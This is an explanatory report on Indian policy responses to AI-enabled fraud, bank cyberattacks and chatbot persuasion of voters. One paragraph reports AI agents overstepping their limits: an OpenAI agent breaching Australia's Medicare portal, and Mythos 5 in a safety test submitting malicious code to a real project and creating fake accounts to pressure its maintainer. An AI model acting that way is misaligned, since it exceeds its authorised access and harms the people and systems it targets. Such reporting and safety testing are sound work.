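In October 2025, Sitharaman described a defence that works even when nobody can tell that a video is fake. SEBI and the NPCI had given registered brokers and mutual funds verified UPI addresses with endings such as .brk and .mf, and SEBI had launched a tool for checking an account before paying into it, as IANS's *I’ve seen several deepfake videos of myself, time to boost cyber defences* (2025) reports. A fake trading site should not be able to get such an address. But customers have to know about the check and use it, and someone who believes the finance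 minister has vouched for a scheme may see no need to check.

The advertising platforms could act earlier because they accept money to show these videos. According to DuckDuckGoose, Hyderabad's cybercrime police summoned Meta, which owns Facebook, on 30 July 2026 to explain its safeguards.

### What the official figures count

India publishes several counts of payment fraud, and they differ greatly. None of the published figures separates fraud that used AI from other fraud.

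| Source | What it counts | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Home Ministry | Losses that victims report to the national cybercrime portal and helpline | ₹225 billion in 2025 |
| RBI | Digital payment frauds that banks conclude were committed on the bank | 5,997 frauds worth ₹359 million in 2025–26 |
| National Crime Records Bureau | Cyber fraud cases recorded by the police | 29,758 cases in 2024, with no data on money lost |

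The RBI's count of payment frauds fell by 98 per cent in two years, from 293,239 in 2023–24. The finance ministry gave these figures to Parliament on 3 August 2026. A note to its answer, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), explains the fall. Under rules issued in July 2024, banks report only payment frauds on the bank itself. This would normally exclude cases where a fake video persuades a customer to send her own money, so the count can no longer be used to measure what the public loses. For 2025–26 it includes only 355 frauds through UPI, which carried about 242 billion payments that year.

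The Home Ministry's figures are the best available guide to losses, though they miss victims who never complain. *Indians lost over Rs 22,845 crore to cyber fraud* (Gupta, 2025; a crore is 10 million) reports losses of ₹228 billion in 2024, about three times the previous year's. *Over 80 per cent of India's cyber fraud losses since 2020* (The New Indian Express, 2026) adds that most of the money lost since 2020 was lost in 2024 and 2025. Losses were about 1.5 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and a six-month count published in July 2026 came to ₹102 billion from 1.27 million complaints, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026). That is a slightly slower pace than in 2025.

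The police categories don't show whether a fraud used AI either. The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) lists them for 2024, including online banking fraud (4,659 cases), card fraud (3,829) and marketing or investment fraud (3,044). A scam using a deepfake of the minister would presumably be counted as marketing or investment fraud, along with schemes that used no AI.

Individual cases prove that criminals use AI to steal, but nobody can tell from the statistics whether AI has increased total fraud, as Sitharaman's claim that it speeds up fraud would imply. Losses did not keep climbing through 2025 and 2026 even though the tools for faking voices and faces improved, so better AI does not simply mean more fraud. The value of UPI payments grew by about a fifth in 2025–26, so losses fell relative to the value of payments.

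Flat losses do not refute her either, because defences were improving over the same period and may have offset a rise in fraud caused by AI. The government says its system for reporting fraud and blocking the money had saved ₹112 billion by the end of June 2026. Scams since 2021 came to more than ₹550 billion, according to Ranjan (2026) in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*.

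Investment scams accounted for more than three-quarters of the money lost to fraud in 2025, so the deepfakes of Sitharaman belong to the type of fraud that caused the largest losses. But investment scams are much older than deepfakes, and some people deceived by the deepfakes might otherwise have fallen for a forged newspaper article.

The Home Ministry could learn a good deal by having investigators check a random sample of a few thousand complaints for fake video or voice. This would still miss some uses of AI, because victims who cannot tell that a machine wrote a message cannot report it as AI fraud. Rediff's *Sitharaman asks fintechs to strengthen risk management to check AI misuse* (2025) reports that Sanjay Bahl, the head of CERT-In, said that year that AI now writes fraudulent emails well enough to fool even attentive people, who used to recognise them. The Home Ministry takes the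 threat seriously and issued an advisory on deepfakes and synthetic identities in June 2026, which Madhyamam's *Centre warns of rising AI deepfake threat to financial security* covers, but a warning about a technique is little evidence of how often criminals use it.

### How MuleHunter.AI works

Vivek Aggarwal addressed the same conference the day before Sitharaman spoke. He is vice-president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. He described the contest with criminals who use AI as "a cat and mouse game" and said that AI could also help find them. According to Rediff's *FATF Urges Fintech To Invest Against Emerging Tech Threats* (2026), he also warned that the industry was investing too little and did not fully appreciate the risk.

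Stopping mule accounts is a sensible investment because a criminal can make another video at almost no cost, but he still needs a real bank account to receive the money, and someone has to open it or lend it to him. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reports that K. Satyanarayana Raju, who heads a new company set up to fight payment fraud, thinks cyber fraud will be hard to control unless banks stop such accounts from being opened.

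The RBI's subsidiary, the RBI Innovation Hub, built MuleHunter.AI to find mule accounts, and the governor at the time, Shaktikanta Das, announced it in December 2024, according to the hub's newsletter (RBIH, 2025). The tool combines transaction data, customer profiles and what the finance ministry calls "ecosystem learning" to give each account a risk score. According to Mathrubhumi, the signals it uses include money arriving from many sources, rapid transfers onward, customers' devices and internet addresses, and fake identity papers.

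Each signal is weak evidence of fraud by itself. A rapid transfer, for example, could be a student receiving money from an aunt and immediately paying her landlord. An innocent explanation is much less likely if forty strangers pay into the account in one day, the money leaves within minutes, and the same phone controls six other accounts. A scoring model weighs these signals together, across far more accounts than bank staff could watch.

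By July 2026, 29 banks had adopted the tool, according to a government answer in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). India has well over a hundred commercial banks and more than a thousand urban co-operative banks, so most still didn't have it. Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the top civil servant for financial services had urged banks to adopt it in April.

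The main published result comes from the RBI itself. The personal finance site EaseMoney, citing a newspaper, reports that Governor Malhotra said at the Delhi School of Economics that the tool was detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month with "a good success rate". A journalist later used India's Right to Information Act to ask for the number of accounts found. The RBI refused, saying that it held the data in trust for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests.

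The figure of 20,000 a month is hard to judge without knowing how many innocent accounts the tool flagged. The RBI also keeps no record of the sums frozen, recovered or refunded, according to another government answer in TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026). There is therefore no way to work out how much money the tool saved victims.

The Home Ministry's separate registry of suspects has grown faster. In March 2026 it held over 2.7 million mule accounts and had led to declined transactions worth ₹95 billion, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). By June it held 3.29 million, according to Komal Gupta's *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (2026). Unless MuleHunter.AI has become much faster since Malhotra gave his figure, most of those additions must have come from other sources, such as victims'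 complaints.

Bank employees also help with some mule accounts, and a risk score is of little use if the employee who receives it is involved in the fraud. TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026) reproduces a government answer to Parliament, which said that police had arrested eight bank employees in one case for allegedly sourcing mule accounts.

### The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform

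MuleHunter.AI scores accounts, while the Digital Payments Intelligence Platform would score each payment as it is made, using data from many banks. Stolen money often crosses several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only the part that passes through its own accounts. With pooled data, the sender's bank could learn that another bank already suspects the recipient.

Raju's company, the Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, will run the platform. Saha reports that, according to Raju, it would rate both the payer and the recipient as low, medium or high risk. A bank could let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one, and investigate a high-risk one or ask for documents. Each bank's board would decide how much risk to accept.

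The first part, a shared registry of suspects, has been running since August 2025, according to the RBI's *Annual Report* (2026). The AI scoring is due in the financial year ending March 2027. By July, seven banks had joined the pilot to share data and train the models. Malhotra still called the platform "proposed" in his speech at the fest, *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* (2026), so it was not yet protecting the public when Sitharaman spoke.

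Banks will be able to check new applicants against the registry and examine more closely anyone listed in it. If one bank lists an innocent person as a suspected mule, that person could have trouble opening an account anywhere.

### Why most alarms can be false

How often such mistakes happen depends on how rare mules are as well as how good the detector is. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe MuleHunter.AI.

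Suppose that banks screen 1,000,000 accounts and that 1 in 1,000 belongs to a mule. The detector catches 90 per cent of mules and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. There are 1,000 mules, so it finds 900. There are 999,000 innocent accounts, so it flags 9,990 of those. The share of flags that are right is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 per cent.

The detector flags eleven innocent customers for every mule, even though it classifies 99 per cent of accounts correctly. It also misses 100 mules.

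One mule account in a thousand is a realistic order of magnitude. India has more than two billion deposit accounts, and the Home Ministry's registry lists 3.29 million mules, or between one and two in a thousand, though it omits undetected ones. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent accounts would flag about 20 million of them if run on two billion accounts.

Banks can do better by demanding stronger evidence before they flag an account, or by checking each flag a second time:

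| Illustrative rule, applied to 1,000,000 accounts | Mules found | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Stricter check: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Two independent checks, each as in the first row | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The gain in the table's last row depends on the second check being independent of the first. Two models that use the same transaction data will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds much less than the table shows. A call to the customer or evidence from another bank is closer to an independent check, and such checks may be the platform's greatest benefit.

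Equal access to AI does not give criminals and banks equal chances, because criminals can tolerate far more errors. If a fraudulent advertisement fools one viewer in 100,000, showing it to the other 99,999 costs the fraudster almost nothing, but a bank that is wrong about 1 per cent of its customers has thousands of angry people to deal with.

### Freezing money

A flag does little harm if it only prompts a bank employee to look at an account, but a lot if it freezes the account automatically. In the first example, automatic freezing would stop 900 mules and leave 9,990 innocent people unable to pay rent or buy medicine.

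On 4 August 2026, the Supreme Court ordered the RBI to set a standard procedure for "debit holds", which stop money from leaving an account. The RBI's first draft came close to automatic freezing. Banks would have had to immediately hold any suspected mule transaction, defined as one of ₹1,000 or more that their monitoring systems, including AI tools, had flagged. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reported these terms two days after Sitharaman's speech. The draft reserved holds on whole accounts for exceptional cases.

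Komal Gupta explains that the final rules, issued on 27 November, allow a bank to place a hold where there is a high degree of suspicion, provided someone at an appropriately senior level approves it. The RBI also warns banks against freezing whole accounts mechanically. In directions quoted by Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026), it states that accounts with suspicious transactions "are not necessarily highly suspicious accounts". Banks must also limit the risk of wrongly identifying genuine transactions. The final rules fit the arithmetic much better than the draft did, and they are close to what Sitharaman meant by keeping responsibility human.

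The customer gets seven days to explain, and the bank then has seven days to decide. If it keeps the hold, it must report the case to the police. If no valid order to continue arrives within 30 days, the bank must release the money on the 31st day, provided its own closer checks have satisfied it. An innocent customer could wait about six weeks, compared with up to 60 days under the draft. That is still a long time to go without wages, so it matters whether the bank holds one payment or the whole account. The customer's right to appeal is part of the wider question of who is responsible for an AI decision.

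Waiting for a manager's approval can give a mule time to empty an account. The best compromise would probably be a short automatic delay on the suspicious payment, with a human deciding on any longer delay. Large banks can staff a fraud desk around the clock, but Komal Gupta doubts that small urban co-operative banks can, even though they must follow the same procedure. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) notes that banks may adopt the procedure before that date but don't have to.

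These holds act on the account that receives the money, while victims of the Sitharaman videos sent the money themselves. Passwords and confirmation codes cannot stop a payment that the customer wants to make. Singapore deals with this more directly by letting the police order a bank to restrict the account of someone who is being deceived. The RBI says it will explore adding delays or other "frictions" to some payments, along with a "kill switch" that lets customers block all debits from their account at once. The switch would help victims of the videos only once they realised they were being deceived.

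The RBI has introduced a one-time reimbursement for victims of small frauds, worth 85 per cent of the loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. Even if the retired captain in Nagpur qualified, he would get back about 2 per cent of his loss.

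## Cyberattacks on banks

In a cyberattack, the thief gets into the bank's own systems and the customer may have done nothing unwise, unlike in the fake-video frauds, where customers sent the money themselves. Sitharaman said that AI lets attackers automate "larger, more sophisticated cyber attacks", Business Standard reported. The danger was still hypothetical when she first raised it with banks in April 2026, but by November CERT-In was reporting successful break-ins at Indian banks and lenders.

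### Claude Mythos and the time to repair

In April, Sitharaman was worried about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced that month but kept from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. These flaws are mistakes that let someone make a program do what it should not, such as show customer records to a stranger. According to Outlook Business, Mythos stands out because it can exploit flaws as well as find them. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair their own flaws first. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that the programme had found over 10,000 flaws worldwide by the time the first Indian organisations joined.

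Finding a software flaw makes a bank safer only if the finder reports it to whoever maintains the software, the maintainer writes a repair (a patch), and the bank installs it. Until then, an attacker who learns of the flaw can exploit it. Publishing a patch also alerts attackers that the flaw exists, so a bank that is slow to install the patch may be in more danger than before.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned in April that frontier models reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours (CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a patch. If attackers need 60 days from the patch's release to build a working attack, the bank installs it in time, but if they need only 12 hours, the bank is exposed for 29 and a half days.

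Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write patches faster. Installing them is harder to speed up, because a bank has to check that a patch does not break anything else and may have to wait for a quiet hour to take a system offline. Unless banks get faster at installing patches, better AI on both sides probably favours the attacker.

### What India did

On 23 April, Sitharaman and the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the heads of India's commercial banks. She called the threat from the latest AI model unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks. She told banks to hire the best security specialists they could find and report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately. She also wanted banks and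 CERT-In to share threat intelligence in real time. OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) records that no attack had yet occurred.

Three days later, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory warning that frontier models could find flaws and run multi-stage attacks with minimal human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* reports that the RBI sent its own advisories to the firms it regulates, and that its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said it was fully equipped to handle the threat. In July, RBI Governor Malhotra told bank chiefs to expand their use of AI while strengthening their safeguards against cyber threats, fraud and misuse of data, according to Outlook Money.

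The most specific guidance came on 25 May, in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It covers organisations in every sector and suggests how quickly they should deal with each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internet-facing or especially valuable systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
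| Critical, and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation has documented other protections |
| Critical, on valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

An organisation can meet most of these deadlines without a patch, for example by disconnecting the affected system or restricting access to it. This is sensible because the maintainer may not have written a patch yet. But if attackers need only hours, even a five-day deadline gives them enough time to attack.

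The deadlines are not binding, as Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* points out, but the six-hour limit for reporting an incident to CERT-In, which the blueprint repeats, comes from legally binding directions of April 2022. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that the April advisory lacks the statutory force of the 2022 directions, but that regulators increasingly treat serious advisories as the standard a firm has to meet. It adds that CERT-In has previously asked firms to show that they followed such advisories.

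### Access to Mythos

India was slower to get Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give it to British financial institutions in April. Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reported that Indian officials confirmed in early June that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access, some of them in banking and finance. Nobody has published their names. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* conflicts with this account, unless the bar was temporary or had exceptions.

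Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. A bank that relied on either model for its defence would have lost access to it overnight.

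Indian officials had argued that sectors such as banking cannot run advanced AI on infrastructure hosted abroad, and pushed for Anthropic to host its models in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would keep sensitive data under Indian jurisdiction, but it might not have kept the models running in June, because the American order applied to who used them, regardless of where they were hosted.

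In mid-July the government was still negotiating for wider access to Mythos. Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" to use other models to look for flaws. These models offered 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). That percentage is hard to interpret, because even if a weaker model finds most of the flaws in a payment system, an attacker with a stronger model needs only one that it missed.

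### How many flaws, and how many repairs

Security researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

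The share of recorded flaws that are exploited has held steady at 1.4 per cent, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled. The number exploited has therefore doubled too, from 700 or fewer in 2025 to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. However, most of the recorded flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and when a friendly researcher finds a flaw first, its maintainer can repair it before a criminal finds it.

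Whether a flaw gets fixed depends a good deal on who maintains the software. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but the gap is too large for bookkeeping alone to explain. Small teams and volunteers maintain much of the software that banks depend on, and they cannot hire enough staff to handle so many reports.

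Because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, banks may be able to cope by first patching those most likely to be exploited. A bank that rushes to install 100 patches chosen at random will, on average, block one or two flaws that attackers use, while risking a breakdown with every patch. CERT-In therefore advises organisations to consider not just severity but also a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and a scoring system that estimates how likely they are to exploit each of the rest. The catalogue can list a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so the estimates become more important as attackers get faster.

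### The November outages and "rogue" AI

Hurried repairs are also risky, as a run of failures in the United States between 11 and 17 November seems to show. The failures hit Microsoft 365, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), while a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the country. At JPMorgan Chase, a software failure on 16 November left some customers unable to transfer money or withdraw cash, and delayed payments involving other institutions. *Banks, Flights and the NSA* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that transactions were back to normal by the evening.

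Many people suspected an attack. On 17 November, a Fortune headline said the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts. The next day, in the same magazine, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) gave a more mundane explanation: technical teams were rushing to fix flaws that AI had uncovered, and some of their patches were causing failures. Experts told Reuters that this was the likely cause of the outages (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same.

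The Intellectualist notes that the failures affected separate systems, and no link to an attack by AI has emerged. The evidence that patches caused the failures is good for the NSA, because the director of national intelligence said so publicly. It is weaker for JPMorgan Chase, where it rests largely on unnamed sources and the general opinion of experts. A bank would also rather admit to a faulty patch than to a break-in, though ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that US officials were still giving the same explanation a week later.

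The outages show a problem with CERT-In's timetable, which sets no minimum time for testing a patch before a bank installs it. Banks normally try a patch on a copy of their systems first, because other programs may rely on the behaviour that the patch changes. A bank with 12 hours to act may have to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and installing an untested patch. Disconnecting the affected part is often the safest choice for a day or two, if customers can manage without it.

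In 2026, AI systems did enter real computer systems without being asked to, though not in these outages. A month before the Hugging Face break-in that helped prompt OpenAI's first pause, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In a July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, says that no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers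 replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. None of these targets was a bank, but the incidents show that AI "going rogue", in Sitharaman's phrase, has happened on a small scale.

### Attacks on Indian lenders

The best evidence for her claim about criminals came after the speech. On 9 October CERT-In warned of Crafty Falcon, its name for a campaign of attacks on financial firms, and in an early November update it described a significant escalation. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets. CERT-In found that the attackers use AI tools that adapt to a victim's defences and carry out much of the attack with little human involvement, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026).

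According to a joint advisory from CERT-In and the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, single cases have involved unauthorised transfers of tens of millions of rupees. The thieves send the money through mule accounts, so the tools for finding such accounts matter here too. *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that the thieves then delete transaction records, which makes it harder to recover the money and presumably to establish how they used AI.

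CERT-In says the AI tools used in these attacks are publicly available. Keeping Mythos away from criminals, though worthwhile, would therefore not have prevented them. In several cases, the attackers didn't need a new flaw because they returned to firms that had not fully fixed weaknesses already identified. They also preferred to attack on weekends and holidays, when fewer people are watching.

Most of the recommended measures are old ones. According to ANI's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, the joint advisory recommends that firms list every interface through which software can order a payment, switch off those they no longer need, and set limits on each transaction and on the daily total. A daily limit is the kind of circuit breaker Sitharaman asked for, and it works against both human and automated theft.

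Three Indian lenders reported cyber incidents at about the same time, and they show how difficult it is to say what AI contributed:

- Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance company, lost ₹78 million from one of its bank accounts, as IANS's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026) reported. The money went to 82 accounts, or about ₹950,000 each.
- State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, learned on 16 October that customer data might be on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. It found personal information in 3,897 of about 375,000 records there, according to The Indian Awaaz's *SBI under cyberattack; 3,897 customer records found on dark web* (2026).
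- AU Small Finance Bank was investigating a possible leak of vehicle-loan customers' data from a platform hosted by the software company Salesforce, according to EconoTimes' *Indian Banks’ Cyber Claims Estimated Above ₹150 Crore* (2026).

IANS mentions all three lenders in its report on Crafty Falcon but does not attribute the incidents to the campaign. Spandana's case fits the pattern best. According to EconoTimes' *Spandana Sphoorty Seeks Recovery After Rs 7.8 Crore Cyber Fraud* (2026), the company's filing dates the transfers to 1 November, which was a Sunday. Thieves targeted weekends long before they had AI, however, so the timing does not show that AI was used. The other two cases involve data rather than stolen money, although fraudsters who telephone victims can use leaked names and phone numbers.

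The RBI responded on 19 October, three days after State Bank of India received its alert. It told financial firms to treat systems affected by leaked passwords or other credentials as compromised until a forensic review clears them, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026).

CERT-In's findings support Sitharaman's claim that attackers use AI to automate their work, but they do not establish that attacks are larger than before. In August 2018, thieves stole about ₹940 million from Cosmos Co-operative Bank in Pune, around twelve times Spandana's loss, without today's AI models. Indian banks' cyber-insurance claims for the current financial year had passed an estimated ₹1.5 billion by the start of November. That figure excludes uninsured losses, but it is under 1 per cent of the ₹225 billion that victims of cyber fraud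 reported losing in 2025, so criminals currently make far more by deceiving customers than by breaking into banks.

CERT-In wrote in its blueprint that AI may let people with little skill launch sophisticated attacks at scale. If so, the main effect could be a larger number of competent attackers, and the greatest risk would be to small lenders that were never worth an expert's time. Crafty Falcon is consistent with this, but IANS did not report how skilled the attackers were or how many firms they robbed.

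CERT-In expects attacks to become increasingly autonomous, and Sitharaman warned of groups that could attack entire national systems. But so far the Indian cases have been thefts and leaks at individual firms, and none has stopped a national payment system from working.

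## Persuasion of voters

Sitharaman's warning about manipulation concerned people's opinions and votes more than their money. The fullest paraphrase of these remarks is in *ఎన్నికల ఫలితాలపై AI ప్రభావం* ("AI's influence on election results", 2026), from the Telugu news site Gulte. According to Gulte, she said that AI can influence people's opinions without their noticing. Software can learn what a person watches, reacts to and cares about, and then show them content chosen for them. If campaigns use it this way, it could affect how people vote and who wins. Gulte reports that she also wanted clear rules on the use of AI where data, money or elections are at stake. This helps to explain Prabhasakshi's phrase about the fine-grained use of language models, which probably meant messages tailored to each person.

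Far more people care about elections than about a digital currency, which helps explain the headlines. Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, is also due to vote in early 2027. But elections had little to do with the conference and are outside Sitharaman's powers. The Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, runs them, and the electronics ministry writes the rules for online platforms.

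There is now strong evidence that a conversation with a language model can change people's political opinions, but much weaker evidence that tailoring messages to the individual makes a big difference.

### The experiments of December 2025

Two large studies of persuasion by chatbots came out in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (no agreement) to 100, discussed it by text with a model that had been told which position to argue for, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

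On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The most persuasive model without special training, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them nearly 12 points. These figures are average shifts, not the percentage of people who changed sides. An average shift of about 9 points could come from everyone moving from 45 to 54, or from one person in eleven swinging from total opposition to total support while nobody else moved.

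Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, studied support for candidates, which is closer to Sitharaman's concern. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, explains that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100 after three rounds of messages. Opponents of the candidate moved more than existing supporters. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her.

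Lin and colleagues found larger shifts, of about ten points, in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, a chatbot also moved opinion by ten points or more on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The American presidential effect was probably smaller because voters had been hearing arguments about Trump for nearly a decade. Neither study included Indian voters, but if this explanation is right, chatbots would have more influence in an Indian state or municipal election with little-known candidates than in a national contest over Modi.

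Vargiu and Nai compare these effects with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage, because Lin and colleagues measured what people said minutes after a conversation, not how they voted. A month later, about a third of the effect remained in the American experiment, and 36 to 42 per cent remained in the British one among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

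The two studies are not fully independent, although they appeared in different journals. David Rand was a senior author of both, according to Scientific American, and Lin also worked on the British study.

### What made a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased persuasion:

| Change to the chatbot | Average gain, in points |
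|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to focus on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person in the conversation | 0.4 |

The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to identify which replies changed people's minds. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A party or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier AI company's help. Requiring those companies to prove their safeguards, as Sitharaman demanded, would not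 affect such a chatbot.

Personal information made little difference, never more than one point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States. It found no clear gain from interaction either, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The gain from conversation is probably real, because Hackenburg's British sample was far larger.

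Sitharaman could still be right about targeting. The British researchers chose the issue and then tested whether personal details improved the argument. A campaign can also choose whom to contact and what to raise, so that a farmer hears about crop prices and his daughter hears about jobs. The experiments did not measure how much those choices help.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. An AI fact-checker, which the British researchers compared with professional ones, rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its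 claims would be inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. In *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models most likely make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when pressed for more and more facts. A ban on false claims would leave voters better informed, but it might not make chatbots much less persuasive.

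Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although they were instructed to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about one side than the other. Nobody has shown whether the same imbalance exists for Indian parties or in Indian languages.

### The follow-up of 2026

Some of the same researchers tested newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. Both groups had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

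AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. A platform that wanted to make chatbots less persuasive could try slowing them down and shortening their replies.

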